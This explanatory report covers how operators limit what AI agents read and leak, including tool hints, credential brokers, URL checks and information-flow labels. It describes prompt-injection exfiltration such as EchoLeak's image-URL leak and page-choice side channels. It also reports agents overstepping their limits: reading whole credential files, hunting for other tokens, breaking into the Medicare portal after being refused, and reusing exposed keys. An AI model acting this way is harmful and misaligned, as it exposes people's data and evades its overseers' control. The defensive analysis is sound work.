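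The protocol's example server for developers has a tool that returns all the running program's environment variables, which often include keys. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), which the project merged in May 2026, added hints to all 18 of the server's tools. The hints accurately mark the environment tool as read-only and closed-world, but a program that skips approval for read-only tools would give the model every key in those variables.

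The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 still has no hint for private data, and the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints. The identity vendor WorkOS described that revision as current in September in *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). The revision adds a field with the values "public" and "private", but this field controls whether shared caches may store a response, and it doesn't apply to the results of tool calls. According to the Model Context Protocol, a working group on hints has six proposals to consider.

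A dishonest developer can also mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files or sends data out. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires programs to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. While the hints were under review, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a program could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The maintainers let each program's developers decide how much weight to give the hints. Most programs trust any server that a user installs, according to the Model Context Protocol, so a user who installs an unfamiliar server often accepts its hints too.

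One safe way to use an untrusted hint is to let it add a check but never remove one, since a dishonest developer gains nothing by making a tool look more dangerous. OpenAI does this in Codex, which always requires approval for a tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only. Similarly, the protocol's default is to treat a tool without hints as one that may change things, destroy data and reach outside parties, although programs vary in how strictly they follow this.

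A firm that runs both the server and the agent has a better option for private data, because the protocol lets developers attach their own fields to a tool. The firm can mark its payroll and mailbox tools as private and program its agent to act on the mark. Ready-made programs will ignore such a field.

### Credentials that an agent finds

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases in which agents got around the limits on their credentials. The security vendor NordLayer found both with a monitoring product it sells. Two cases are too few to tell how common the problem is, but they show how it can arise from ordinary work.

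In one case, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a copy of the project without the file, it read all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then reported the leak to the engineer and recommended replacing the credentials.

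The instructions had authorised the assistant to use one token, but the file contained several. A rule that required only a reason to open the file would have allowed the read. If a broker had attached the GitLab token to each request, the assistant would have had no reason to open the file, or to search elsewhere if it was missing.

Anthropic gives a similar example, in which an agent searched for other tokens after a login error. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to complete the user's task and the search looks like reasonable problem-solving. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks scans of credential stores, but it doesn't check when an agent opens files inside the project, which could include a settings file like the one in NordLayer's case.

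Some standard arrangements leave keys within an agent's reach. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers that communicate through standard input and output, as many local ones do, should take their credentials from the environment instead of using the protocol's OAuth procedure. To protect those keys, an operator can run each server in a separate process or container that the agent's commands can't inspect. Routing all logged-in traffic through the broker also gives the operator a single place to refuse keys it didn't issue.

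In NordLayer's other case, an employee wanted an assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the company's Model Context Protocol connection appeared to block them. The employee, not the assistant, suggested creating a separate access token, and the assistant confirmed that this worked. TechRadar notes that the employee may only have wanted convenience.

The company had apparently restricted one route to the pages, but Confluence still accepted another. A rule on the Confluence server, such as a ban on personal tokens for those pages, would have covered both. But it would have left the employee without the information, so the company would still have needed a way for staff to request access.

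### What the separation costs

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A broker adds more work, since the firm must write templates, choose how long tokens last and keep the broker running. Silverlock reduces this work by using one template for each kind of task, so the firm doesn't have to set permissions for each run. Templates suit a nightly check of the accounts better than a general assistant whose manager asks for something new every hour.

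Narrow access also breaks tasks. A token may expire before a slow job finishes, or a colleague may have filed a contract in a folder the agent can't read. If this happens overnight, nobody is there to approve more access, and the morning report isn't ready. Staff notice the missing report but rarely notice a leak that the limit prevented, so the people who set permissions have a reason to grant broad access. Silverlock observes that they may grant too much to avoid support requests. Auth0 describes a common result, in which a user gives an agent all of their own permissions and the agent keeps them for every later task. Tired users who write broad allow-rules add to the problem.

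Silverlock proposes using records of past runs to correct the templates. If a permission goes unused in many successful runs, the system suggests removing it. If the same refusal keeps causing legitimate work to fail, it suggests adding the permission. A person decides whether to make the change, which applies only to future tasks. The records can mislead, because an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

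The simplest measures are to give the agent a logged-out browser and a working folder that contains no passwords, and neither requires a broker. A broker with templates is easier to justify when an agent reads payroll, medical or customer records.

Suppose that in the earlier hypothetical week of 1,000 reads, 700 use the open channel, 270 fall within the task's token and 30 need more scope. A person then reviews the 30. Any improper read among the other 970 goes ahead without review, and broader templates will put more of the week's 10 improper reads in that group.

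## Keeping private data from leaving after it has been read

A narrow credential limits what an agent can read, but it doesn't control where the text goes once the agent has read it. After the purchasing assistant opens a supplier's contract, it may search the web, write an email or post in a chat channel, and any of these can reveal the contract's prices to an outsider. An operator can check each outgoing request for signs of private data. The operator's program can also record who may see each piece of data and compare that with its destination before the data is sent.

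### How fetching a public page can leak data

If an attacker gets an agent to add private data to a web address, the data reaches the site as soon as the agent requests the page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the user may notice nothing, because an agent can send such a request in the background while it loads an image or previews a link. A rule that only sorts reads into public and private would allow the request as a harmless public read.

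EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, used this route. Microsoft fixed the flaw. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes how the attack worked. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and the recipient did not have to open the email. Copilot retrieved it along with the recipient's files from SharePoint and OneDrive, then encoded sensitive data in an outgoing web address. According to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, the address was for an image. The article also lists two similar leaks with vulnerability numbers from 2026.

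Copilot worked with the victim's permissions, so it opened only files the victim could open, and a check on access alone would have allowed every read.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send the data out. In Copilot's case, these were the files, the attacker's email and the image address. An operator can stop the theft by removing any one of the three, because the agent then lacks the data, the attacker's instruction or a way to send the data out.

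Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta wants human supervision or another reliable check on the agent's actions. The last property is wider than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file.

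An operator can apply the Rule of Two from a list of the agent's tools, but the test is imprecise. An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. For example, an agent that reads bug reports from strangers and can edit the code might break the product without having seen any private data. Much ordinary work also breaks the rule. Fetching a live web page both brings in untrusted text and sends out an address, so the purchasing assistant has all three properties as soon as it has a browser and one contract. An operator who needs all three can restrict one of them, and the outgoing channel is often the easiest to restrict.

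### Checking an address against a public index

Letting an agent open only well-known sites narrows the ways private data can leave, but OpenAI gives two reasons why this falls short. Many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a request that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people learn to click through the warnings.

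Lists of trusted domains also go out of date. Kolhe reports that in the 2025 ForcedLeak case, the trusted list for Salesforce's agent product still included a domain whose registration had expired. Someone could buy the domain for $5 and use it as an approved route for taking data out.

OpenAI instead checks whether the complete address was already public:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
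2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it without asking.
4. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. The user then decides whether to open it.

This works because an address that the crawler found independently is very unlikely to contain data from one user's conversation. An attacker can own an indexed site, but if the agent adds a customer's name to the end of one of its addresses, the new address no longer matches the indexed one. ChatGPT also appears to accept any address the user has typed, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported this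 type of leak to OpenAI in early 2023.

Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's chat product. According to Willison, the page-fetching tool may open only exact addresses that the user entered or that the companion search tool returned. A researcher found that the tool also accepted links inside pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's page could supply new addresses. This exception defeated the purpose of the rule, because the safety of an address depends on who was able to write it.

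OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak user data through the address itself. An indexed page can still contain false claims or planted instructions, and an agent that follows those instructions might leak data by email. The check also protects only the products that use it. Embrace The Red found that the December 2023 version of the check was missing from the macOS and iOS apps, and warns that developers may overlook the new one too.

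### What a choice of page can give away

The index stops an agent from writing new addresses, but the agent still chooses which known pages to open, and the site's owner can see those choices. A choice among 64 known pages conveys 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64. A six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so an agent can leak it in four fetches. A contract of 30,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 40,000 fetches. The remaining leak is therefore a serious risk for passwords and codes, but stealing long documents this way is impractical.

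Embrace The Red proposes two remedies for this weakness, which it says OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. The program could cache each page for a few minutes, so that a second request in that time doesn't reach the site, or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session.

Both remedies restrict long messages much more than short ones. With 64 pages and no repeats, an attacker can receive at most 64 requests. But requests for four different pages, received in order, can still form 64 × 63 × 62 × 61, or about 15 million, sequences, enough to encode any six-digit code. If the requests arrive out of order, as Embrace The Red says they may, the number falls to about 635,000. That is fewer than the million possible codes, so the attacker needs a fifth page. An operator who wants to protect a short code should keep it out of the agent's context.

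### Labels that travel with the data

An address check covers only one way for data to leave, but labels can cover all of them because they stay with the data and the program can compare them with any destination. The general method, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides it into three steps for agents: labeling each piece of data as it comes in, passing the labels on to everything derived from it, and checking them before each tool call.

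Each piece of data has two labels. The confidentiality label records who may see the data, and can be "public", "private" or a list of people. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an attacker could have written the data and "trusted" otherwise.

When the agent combines two sources, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted. For lists of readers, the program keeps only the people who appear on both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. A summary of both may go only to B and C:

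{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A program cannot easily determine which parts of a model's context influenced a given sentence. It therefore gives the whole context one label, which combines the strictest restrictions on any of the data in it, and attaches that label to whatever the model writes next.

Costa and colleagues then set out two rules. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Under the integrity rule, the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. A prompt injection can still mislead the agent under the confidentiality rule, but the rule limits what the attacker can gain.

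Microsoft shows how the confidentiality rule can prevent a leak even when there is no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in his inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. After the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply automatically.

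### A contract first and a public page second

Suppose the purchasing assistant has to check whether a supplier's delivery charges match its contract. The charges are on the supplier's public website.

1. The manager's request contains nothing confidential, so the context starts with the label "public".
2. The assistant opens the contract, which only the purchasing department and the supplier may read. The context now has that restriction too.
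3. The assistant proposes to fetch the page of delivery charges. The model wrote the address after it had read the contract, so the address inherits the contract's label.
4. The program compares the label with the destination. The site's logs may be open to a hosting company or an advertising firm, neither of which may read the contract. The program therefore blocks the fetch or asks the manager.

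The address is probably harmless, which would make this a false alarm. The program can't determine that from the label, because a harmless address has the same label as one with a contract price at the end.

If the assistant knows in advance which public pages it needs, it could avoid the problem by fetching them before it opens the contract. The operator could also combine labels with the public index and let the assistant open any indexed address, whatever the label. The choice of page would still leak a small amount of information, which matters little for a contract but would matter for a password.

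The program can also keep the contract's text out of the model's context by storing it under a name such as "contract_1", which the model can use to refer to the text without seeing it. The context stays public, so the assistant can still fetch the page. Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, both from 2025, use this method. The method builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that can use tools and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

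### FIDES

In FIDES, the main model plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, the program hides that data in a named variable. The main model can pass the variable to another tool or query a separate, quarantined model about it. For the contract, the main model could have the quarantined model extract the delivery clause, then put the answer, still hidden, in a report to the manager.

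Sometimes the next step depends on what the data contains. The main model can then get an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records this form in the label, so an operator can allow a yes-or-no answer where they would block free text. The main model can also open the variable in full, but the context then takes on the stricter label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them.

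The checks reduced the amount of ordinary work that the agents completed. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent finished when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES averaged about 50 per cent across the four settings, against about 84 per cent for the unprotected agent. Some failures were by design, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. Others were the model's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 per cent. Both models are now old, so current models may lose less.

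The perfect security score depends on accurate labels. The researchers applied the untrusted label to every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, but an operator has no list of where real attacks will come from. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. In that version, data from a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If the unlabeled tool reads payroll data, the agent can post salaries without triggering a check.

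FIDES also doesn't guarantee protection against indirect leaks, in which private data affects what the agent does but never appears in what it sends. For example, an agent that opens one public page if a contract has expired and another if it hasn't reveals the answer to anyone who sees both pages' logs. Costa and colleagues left such leaks out because preventing them would mean banning almost every public action after a private read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases where data influenced an action indirectly, and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases where no data had flowed. The paper presents a competing tracker, so its choice of cases may favour that design, but the misses are consistent with the limitation Costa and colleagues describe.

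### CaMeL

In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads any data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a quarantined model without tools then extracts values from contracts, emails and web pages, while an interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states that the interpreter also records which sources influenced each value and which components may read it.

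The privileged model would write the address of the delivery charges page into the program before anyone opened the contract, so the address could not contain the contract's prices. But the plan can't change in response to what the agent finds. If the contract refers to a price schedule in another folder, CaMeL can't add a step for it, whereas FIDES can look at the text and accept a stricter label.

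Reports of how much work CaMeL completes vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a figure of 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran an adapted version of CaMeL and recorded 29 of 97 tasks, or 30 per cent, against 59 for SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in that test. The rerun deserves some caution because a competitor adapted and tested the system, but the difference also shows how much CaMeL depends on its setup. The privileged model writes the program before any tool has returned results, so it needs each tool's output format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed them to complete a reasonable share of tasks.

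A newer system, ELBA, lets the model that reads untrusted text keep using tools, subject to its labels. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), with policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. With policies off, both systems resisted all 105 attacks. AgentDojo's Slack attacks may therefore have become too weak to show how much protection the policies add, but the test still measures how much the policies reduce task completion.

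Both designs also use more tokens because they make extra calls to a model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted them for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

CaMeL can also leak private data indirectly. Tallam and Miller point out that an outsider may learn something private from how often a program repeats a request, whether it stops with an error, or how long it takes. They suggest capping the number of repeats and asking the user when that number depends on private data.

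### Fewer labels and fewer questions

Strict labels accumulate over a long session, and so many sources may have influenced the context that almost nobody is allowed to read what the agent writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and observes that it defeats the purpose of tracking labels, since every output ends up with the same one. If an operator sends each blocked action to a person, that person will then be asked to review nearly everything.

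One response is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this, and reports that it removed significantly more unnecessary labels than six of the seven methods it compared. None of 34 attack calls got past a rule against acting on untrusted data. Sightline kept the necessary labels in almost all attack cases, but when it drops one by mistake, it allows a leak that the stricter method would have stopped.

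Another response is to label tools instead of data. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool and database fixed attributes and sets rules for which paths between them the program should allow, block or refer to the user. It reports that no benchmark attack succeeded and that the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. Labeling tools takes less work to set up than labeling data, but if a whole mailbox has one label, the rules treat Priya's sales figures and a lunch invitation the same way.

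An agent can also take the rules into account when it plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and policies that apply to it. The paper also counts how many actions would need a person's approval, which earlier tests had left out. Many products ask for approval of every consequential action, so an unprotected agent that finishes 84 per cent of its tasks may do so only with a lot of human help. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

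The agent asks for approval less often partly because it asks about data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user once whether the email is trustworthy, then do all ten without asking about each one. But Kolluri and colleagues deliberately kept a separate approval for each disclosure of private data, because whether the agent may reveal something depends on who will receive it and why.

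These counts come from runs without attacks, in which the researchers assumed that a person would approve every request on a successful task. The counts measure how often an agent interrupts people, not how well people respond.

### When the audience is wider than the asker

An agent can also leak data by answering where people without access to that data can read the reply. Kolhe retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel and lets it use her credentials. A junior analyst asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent uses the officer's access to open the salary schedules and replies in the channel, where everyone can see what the chief executive earns. This would happen even if the officer had asked the question herself.

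Kolhe wants the agent, before it retrieves anything, to work out which data every member of the channel may see and get a credential for only that data. The salary schedules would then never enter its context. He leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells software of this kind. The four real incidents he cites all involved attackers, so they don't show how often agents leak data to colleagues by accident.

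Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, its chat software, checks the audience later, when the agent is about to post. It looks up the channel's members and compares them with the list of people allowed to read the message. If some members aren't on the list, a human reviewer gets a request that names them. This is more useful than a general warning because the reviewer can see exactly who would learn something new.

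But the sample policy allows any message from a trusted context without comparing the two lists. Microsoft wanted to stop prompt injections from causing disclosures while leaving users free to share what they choose. If the program counts the analyst's question and the firm's own salary files as trusted, the salaries still go to the channel. An operator who wants to prevent accidental leaks would have to remove the exception for trusted contexts and accept more requests for approval.

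Checking before retrieval is safer, but it can make the agent less useful to a large channel, since there is often little that every member may see. It also blocks some reasonable questions. The analyst may need only the total budget, which reveals no one's salary, but the agent can't calculate it without the individual figures. With a check before replying, the agent could calculate the total and ask the officer whether to release it. It could also send the answer to her privately. Neither check covers people who join the channel later and can read its history.

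### Asking at the read or at the exit

The main advantage of asking for approval only when data is about to leave is that it interrupts people less, since many private reads never lead to a disclosure. Suppose the purchasing assistant opens ten contracts to write a comparison for the manager. If every private read needed approval, the assistant would have to ask ten times. If only disclosures needed approval, it wouldn't have to ask at all when the report goes only to the manager, and would ask once if it then tries to quote a price to a supplier.

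A reviewer can also decide more easily whether an agent should send data than whether it should read it. Before the agent reads a file, the reviewer has only a file name and perhaps a reason, but before it sends anything, they can see the actual text and the recipient. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, the confirmation request shows the information that the agent would send.

Checking data on its way out is too late if the agent should not have read it at all. By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not the final answer to the user, so a manager who asks for a colleague's salary would receive it if the agent's credential covered payroll. Developers can extend the checks to answers, as Costa and colleagues note, but the agent would still have read the salary. Microsoft suggests that a program can allow any tool without conditions if the tool's hints mark it as read-only and limited to a closed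 set of data, and a payroll query can carry both hints.

Reading private data can disclose it when an outside company runs the model. In an example from Microsoft, an attacker's bug report contains instructions for an agent to open a file of passwords and post them publicly. FIDES allows the agent to open the file and blocks only the post. The passwords don't become public, but by then the program has sent them to the model's provider. An operator could treat the provider as another recipient and check the data's label before each request to the model. The decision would then come when the agent reads the data, at the same point as a check on access.

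An exit check also has to cover every way data can leave and preserve the data's labels. Microsoft says the experimental version in GitHub's command-line agent doesn't yet cover all tools. Labels can also be lost when an agent saves notes. If it saves a contract price in a file and a later session loads that file without its label, the program may treat the price as public.

An assistant can wait to ask for approval until data is about to leave, provided that the user is entitled to read the data and the system labels its sources and controls how data leaves. For example, the assistant could open contracts from the user's department without asking, but ask before giving a price from them to a rival supplier. It needs approval before opening a colleague's mailbox, because the colleague's privacy is lost as soon as the mailbox is opened.

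## Private reads that went ahead without review

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents in training or testing had read non-public data on other organisations' systems. In the best documented case, an OpenAI agent accessed a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. No person reviewed the agent's requests before it sent them. India's computer emergency response team described similar cases in October, in less detail, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone reviewed those reads.

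### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret published information by giving them research questions like those a user might ask. In June it gave one to an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards of its public products. The question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement.

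Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported the order of events from documents the government later released. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Researchers use this portal to look up aggregate figures, and the agent reportedly began by doing the same. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent broke in after the portal denied it access to some information. The agent had found a weakness in the public reporting page that let it reach files on the server without an account or password.

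According to OpenAI's statement, the model ran commands on the server, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It also read the service's source code while still looking for the spending figure. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that the portal doesn't hold such records, so the model's restraint probably had little to do with it.

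OpenAI discovered the access only when it began searching the records of billions of earlier runs, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as low and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 23 November the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament.

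The first assessments were incomplete. OpenAI wrote in the September email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for the minister. OpenAI later said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Marles also called the agents' activity on three other Australian sites "entirely normal" and said they had accessed only public information. OpenAI then disclosed that a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales had returned configuration details and operational logs to a model. It also said that agents had used an exposed key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and that it was unclear how much of that system's information should have been accessible.

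Marles called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", according to ITPro, and Jo Briskey, who chairs a parliamentary committee on AI, used the same words at a hearing on 6 October. Marles also told the public that the impact was "relatively minor", Information Age reported. These judgements are compatible because an agent's behaviour can be unacceptable even when it causes little harm. An operator who records only the harm would file this case as trivial, although the same behaviour on a server with patient records could have been very serious.

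### Where a rule could have held the agent

A rule that escalated only credentialed reads would have missed the Medicare access, since the agent used no password. A rule that allowed reads from public government websites would have missed it too. The sequence shows where a different rule could have worked:

1. The agent looks for published figures at the Institute of Health and Welfare.
2. It tries to get around that site's access controls and fails.
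3. It uses the Medicare portal's reporting page in the normal way.
4. The portal refuses some of its requests.
5. It sends a request intended to make the server do something other than return a report.
6. It reads internal files and writes files of its own.

The program could have held the request at step 5, before it reached the server and before the agent had seen anything private. It could have done so because the portal had just refused the agent, or because the new request did not fit the page's ordinary use. Ordinary code can often detect a refusal, but recognising an abnormal request requires either a list of the requests the page accepts or a reviewer who understands what the request would do. A rule that required approval only for writing files would not have applied until step 6, when the agent may already have read some of the files.

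The attempt at step 2 was an even earlier warning. If the program had stopped the run there, the agent would not have reached the Medicare portal.

A person who received the question "Allow the agent to read from the Medicare statistics site?" would probably have said yes. The site is public, the figures are aggregates and the task is harmless. To make a good decision, the reviewer would have needed to know four things:

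- the agent's task, and that it was supposed to use only published statistics
- that the portal had already refused it
- in plain words, what the new request would make the server do
- that nobody at Services Australia had agreed to this kind of access

With that information the decision is easy, because an exercise about skin medicines does not justify breaking into a government server. The agent could have reported that it couldn't find the figure. The reviewer would not have needed to know which files were on the server, which nobody at OpenAI could have told them.

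Human review would still have been hard to arrange at this scale. If one run in a million had produced a question for a reviewer, billions of runs would have produced thousands. For training, automatically refusing the request and ending the run is more practical. India's computer emergency response team recommends an automatic stop when an agent under test touches an outside system that nobody has approved.

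OpenAI has since gone further and now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This prevents this kind of read as long as the isolation holds, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break the isolation.

### The Indian advisory

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) published *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, an advisory it classed as critical, on 15 October 2026. AI companies had told CERT-In that their agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations "during research and evaluation activity" (quoted in Aryan, *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*). The agents had read business records that included personal data and confidential material.

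The agents got in through credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in configuration files and public code repositories, and through cloud services with overly broad permissions. In some cases, agents recovered and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. As in the FBI crime-statistics case, an operator could have refused any request that carried a key it had not issued. That check might not have stopped access through the cloud services, because their permissions were too broad.

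The advisory also covers criminals who deliberately use AI tools to break into Indian companies. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) describes them separately from agents that exceeded a research task. CERT-In's finding that attacks now do their damage within hours instead of days is about the criminals, not those agents.

The Indian cases are in one respect more serious than the Medicare case, because the agents did read personal data, but there is much less public evidence about them. CERT-In did not name the AI companies, models or affected organisations, or say how many organisations or records were involved, according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*. The account of what the agents did also comes from the companies that ran them. The advisory is good evidence that such reads happen,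 but nobody can use it to estimate how often.

### What a missed private read costs

An agent's private reads harm people and organisations by exposing their data. In the Medicare case, the exposure was small for patients, although source code and credentials can help someone plan a later attack. The exposure may have been larger in India, but nobody outside the investigations can tell without knowing whose records the agents opened.

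The holder of the data has to investigate even if the read turns out to be harmless, because it can't know that in advance. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight, brought in penetration testers (specialists who look for weaknesses by attacking a system) and searched the portal's logs to check OpenAI's account. The agency then formed a team to repair the portal's code, and the minister asked it to move the data to a better protected government site. Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents* reports stricter advice from CERT-In, which says that after a credential leak or a confirmed intrusion, organisations should treat their systems as compromised until forensic specialists have cleared them.

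The company that ran the agent also has to investigate. OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). Its own models do much of the work, on about 7,000 graphics processors. The review goes back to November 2025, and OpenAI expects it to take months.

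The review behind these figures covers all of OpenAI's agent incidents, including unauthorised changes to websites and the use of other people's passwords, so the figures don't measure the cost of a missed private read. Most of the expense comes from searching records in which nothing went wrong, so the review would be expensive even if it found very little. A firm with one assistant and a month of logs would have far less to search.

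Notification adds work for both OpenAI and the organisations it notifies. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but this isn't a count of break-ins or private reads. *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, reports the company's emphasis that a notice does not necessarily mean an organisation's systems were compromised. When an agent's activity exposes a possible weakness, OpenAI prefers to notify the organisation even if it can't tell whether the information was meant to be public, so the organisation must then find out.

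OpenAI attributed the four weeks between its discovery of the Medicare case and its email to "validating and investigating the facts". An early notice is more likely to contain mistakes, but OpenAI's email still contained a mistake after four weeks, and the weakness stayed open while the company checked. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary hearing that the company had learnt it was better to inform people with partial information. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would notify the authorities within days, as Information Age reported.

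Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, proposes that such notices should state at least which system the agent reached, roughly when, what kinds of data were involved, how the agent got access, what the operator did to stop it, and what evidence the operator has kept. An operator can supply these details only if it logged each request when the agent made it.

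Legal risk can also change quickly. On 18 September, officials advised the minister that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. Less than a week later, Albanese announced that the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Government sources thought a breach of Australian law unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report citing the broadcaster ABC. The incident also strengthened the government's case for compulsory reporting of such incidents and for an AI safety law, which it hopes to pass in early 2027. Both would also apply to other AI companies.

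Lost trust is the hardest harm to measure. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had work to do to rebuild trust with Australians. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites a survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. Pollsters ran the survey in August, before the public knew about the Medicare case, so it doesn't measure the case's effect. Much of the anger was also about what OpenAI did afterwards. Albanese complained that the company took "way too long" and sent its notice to a public mailbox. A prompt call to the right official would not have undone the read, but it might have prevented much of the lost trust.

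### Why misses go uncounted

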